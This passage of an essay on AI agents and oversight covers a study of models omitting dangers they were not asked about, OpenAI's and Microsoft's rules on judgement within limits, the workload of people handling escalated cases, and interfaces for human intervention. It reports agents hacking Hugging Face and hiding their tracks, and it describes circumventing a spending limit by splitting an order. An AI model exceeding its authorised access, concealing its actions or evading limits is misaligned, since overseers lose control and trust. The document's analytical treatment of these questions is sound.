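An agent can't escalate a problem that its output never mentions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether models report a danger that they were not asked about. Each of 64 written radiology cases contained a nodule in the lung, which was the subject of the task, and a separate, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received every case with three different instructions. The percentages are the share of cases in which the model mentioned the dangerous finding:

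| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule | Report only the nodule and mention nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | about 100 | 9 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o** | about 100 | 8 | 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | about 100 | 48 | 0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | about 100 | 53 | 0 |

The last column proves little, since the models had been told to mention nothing else. The middle column is more worrying, because models asked for a detailed work-up were still free to point out that the patient might be about to die, and the same models reported the danger when the instruction was broad.

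The effect was weaker in 36 driving cases, where the hazards were more obvious. Across the seven models Shin tested, the gap ranged from minimal to complete, and one leading model reliably reported dangers whatever the task, so companies should test the model they plan to use. The radiology cases came from templates, and language models judged the answers, with spot checks by Shin, so the exact rates may not carry over to real reports.

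People also miss things they are not looking for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83 percent of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. The Halden crews who attended only to what the current step mentioned had a similar difficulty.

Shin also had a separate process with an open-ended instruction check the first model's work in 24 cases, and it restored every missing finding. An expense agent could have a similar check that looks for anything odd about a claim without referring to the written steps. This would cost more, and across a large number of ordinary claims it might raise many false alarms that somebody would have to read.

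### Judgement within limits, or failing the task

Developers have to decide what a model should do when it detects that its instructions don't settle a case. OpenAI and Microsoft each published an answer in autumn 2026.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October, the company explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The blogger thezvi quotes the main argument in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It says that a model that follows instructions only in their literal sense will fail in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", which is where its abilities are most needed. It also says that a model that privately decides what somebody really wants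 substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

OpenAI takes a middle course between these, in which the model uses the evidence it has about what people want and lets them correct it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the Spec's examples, in which a model comparing job offers may take into account that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible. In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before ordering, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than ignore the old email or act on it without telling the user.

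This freedom has firm limits. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer. The model must support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly.

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must stay within their authorised scope, use only the access that the task requires, and stop when their authorisation expires. They may not set goals of their own, extend their access or hide their actions from human auditors. According to Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI*, a model should fail a task that it can complete only by breaking these rules, and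 a violation counts as a failure even if the model completed the task.

The two positions look opposed, but they mostly concern different situations. OpenAI's argument is about instructions that are silent or unclear, and Microsoft's rule is about instructions that stand in the way. A few expense claims show where they part:

- **A claim for exactly $250.** Neither reading clearly breaks a rule, so Microsoft's rule about failing the task does not settle the matter, though its limits on scope favour leaving the decision to a person. Under OpenAI's approach, the model could look at how the company handled earlier claims, state its assumption and ask if it was still unsure.
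- **A $400 purchase that the agent could split into two orders of $200.** Both companies rule this out. It would be a way around the limit.
- **A $300 repair to a leaking pipe on a Sunday, with no manager answering.** Neither company's approach lets the model simply approve it. But a model that stopped at "over $250" would leave the water running, while one that considered the purpose of the request might look for somebody else with the authority to approve it, or suggest turning off the water.

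The best reason for Microsoft's rule, which treats every violation as failure, is what some agents have done to finish a task. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it "a warning shot". An agent with a strong drive to complete its task can nearly always find an argument that a rule was not meant for the present case, and Microsoft's rule removes the reward for finding one. The rule is also easier to check, because an auditor can see from the records whether an agent used an account without permission, but may need much longer to decide whether its judgement was good.

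Failing a task causes its own problems, especially halfway through. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), one of Microsoft's planned tests checks whether a model stops a file transfer on request without reversing the finished part on its own initiative. Leaving the finished part alone seems right, since reversing it would be another action that nobody authorised. But a person then has to deal with a half-finished transfer, and needs a record of which files have moved.

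OpenAI's approach is better suited to ordinary office work, where most gaps are small and an agent that failed at each one would be useless. Its weakness is that it relies on the model's judgement in the cases that are hardest to test. The blogger thezvi complained that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach readers or models what to do in difficult cases. The pad thai order illustrates this. Asking about the allergy takes a few seconds and could prevent a death, so almost no theory of judgement would count against it.

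How much an agent should ask also depends on how often the question will come up. Suppose an answer takes $5 of a manager's time, a wrong decision costs $100, and the agent is 99 percent likely to have read the rule correctly. For a single claim, the expected loss from guessing is $1, so guessing is cheaper. But an agent may read the rule the same way every time. If 200 such claims arrive in a year, the expected loss is

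200 × 0.01 × $100 = $200

and one $5 question would prevent it, provided that somebody records the answer where the agent will use it. The figures are invented, but they suggest that agents should ask about recurring ambiguities even when they are fairly sure. The calculation also depends on the agent having a realistic estimate of its own accuracy. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence in people is a reason to check that in models too.

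Neither document is evidence of how models behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft accepts that written objectives alone cannot ensure good behaviour and that models may act differently in ambiguous or new situations. Both documents are also written instructions, so they have the same difficulty as the expense rule. OpenAI addresses this openly by applying its advice about literal readings to the Spec as well.

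### The people who receive the cases

Both approaches send some cases to people. As in control rooms, automating the easy cases leaves people with a harder mix. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a day, of which 800 take 3 minutes each and 200 take 15. The work adds up to 5,400 minutes. If agents take over all 800 easy cases, 3,000 minutes remain. The office has automated 80 percent of its cases but only 44 percent of the work, so cutting its staff by 80 percent would soon create a long backlog.

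The job also changes for those who stay. In eight hours, one person used to handle about 89 cases, 18 of them hard. Now the same person handles 32, all hard. Whether that is worse depends on the person and the job. Some people would be glad to lose the routine work, while others may have used it to rest between hard cases. To find out, a company would need to compare error rates, time per case and staff turnover before and after it introduced the agents, and separate hard cases from easy ones in both periods.

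A case that comes from an agent also differs from one that comes directly from a customer because it may include the agent's account of the problem. Shin reports an experiment in which doctors reading chest X-rays did roughly 40 percent worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, regardless of whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. The doctors were not handling escalated cases, so the experiment does not measure how hard that work is. It does suggest that a confident but wrong summary could mislead the person who is supposed to correct it, and that labelling the summary as AI-generated would give little protection.

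This is especially concerning in escalated cases, because an agent's account is more likely to be wrong when the agent could not settle the case. A company could have staff look at the original claim before they see the agent's proposal, though this would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save. The extra time is probably not worth it for claims of $250, but it may well be for a scan.

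### Designing for intervention

A person who disagrees with an agent needs a better option than just stopping it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change that a person makes to an automated process before the automation takes over again. Its first example is a car that parks itself. The driver can pause the car while small children pass. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can take the wheel or tell the car to turn further from the tree this time.

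Herrmann extends the idea to systems that decide individual cases. His main kinds of intervention would look like this for an expense agent:

| What the person does | Example with the expense agent |
|---|---|
| **Rejects a decision until there is new information** | Turns down a claim without a receipt, which the agent takes up again when the receipt arrives |
| **Changes the decision in one case** | Approves a $250 claim by hand |
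| **Changes a threshold or rule for one case** | Lets a single claim through under a $300 limit |
| **Changes a rule to see what would happen** | Runs last year's claims against a $300 limit |
| **Changes a rule for certain future cases** | Raises the limit for staff at next month's conference |

Herrmann argues that for this to work, the interface has to show a useful selection of what the system is doing, suggest possible interventions, and let people start, end and sometimes reverse them quickly. People also need to know why the system went wrong. A car may head for the tree because its camera is dirty or because nobody designed it to consider soil, and the driver should respond differently in each case.

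He does not want people to watch the system constantly. If they have to intervene repeatedly, the company should change or replace it. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how people who aren't watching will know when to intervene. To catch problems that the agent does not escalate, the company would need something like Shin's open-ended check, or a person who regularly reads a sample of the cases the agent settled alone.

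Intervention can also give people some of the practice that automation takes away. In another of Herrmann's examples, an AI system predicts that a pump will fail. The operator has a spare ready, so there is little risk in leaving the old pump running to see whether the prediction comes true. Doing so teaches the operator something about both pumps and the software. Herrmann's chapter is a design argument with worked examples, and he does not measure whether people with such controls make better decisions.

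He insists that interventions should end by themselves, whereas Nakayama and colleagues want to preserve every correction so that nobody has to make it twice. Each view suits some cases. If a manager lets one $280 claim through because a flight was cancelled, that exception should lapse, or it may become the normal limit, just as the buckets at Tokai became the normal equipment. But if a manager decides that $250 needs approval, the company should add that to the procedure. The agent's log might record both decisions in much the same way, as a person changing an outcome, so somebody who understands the reason has to decide which to keep.
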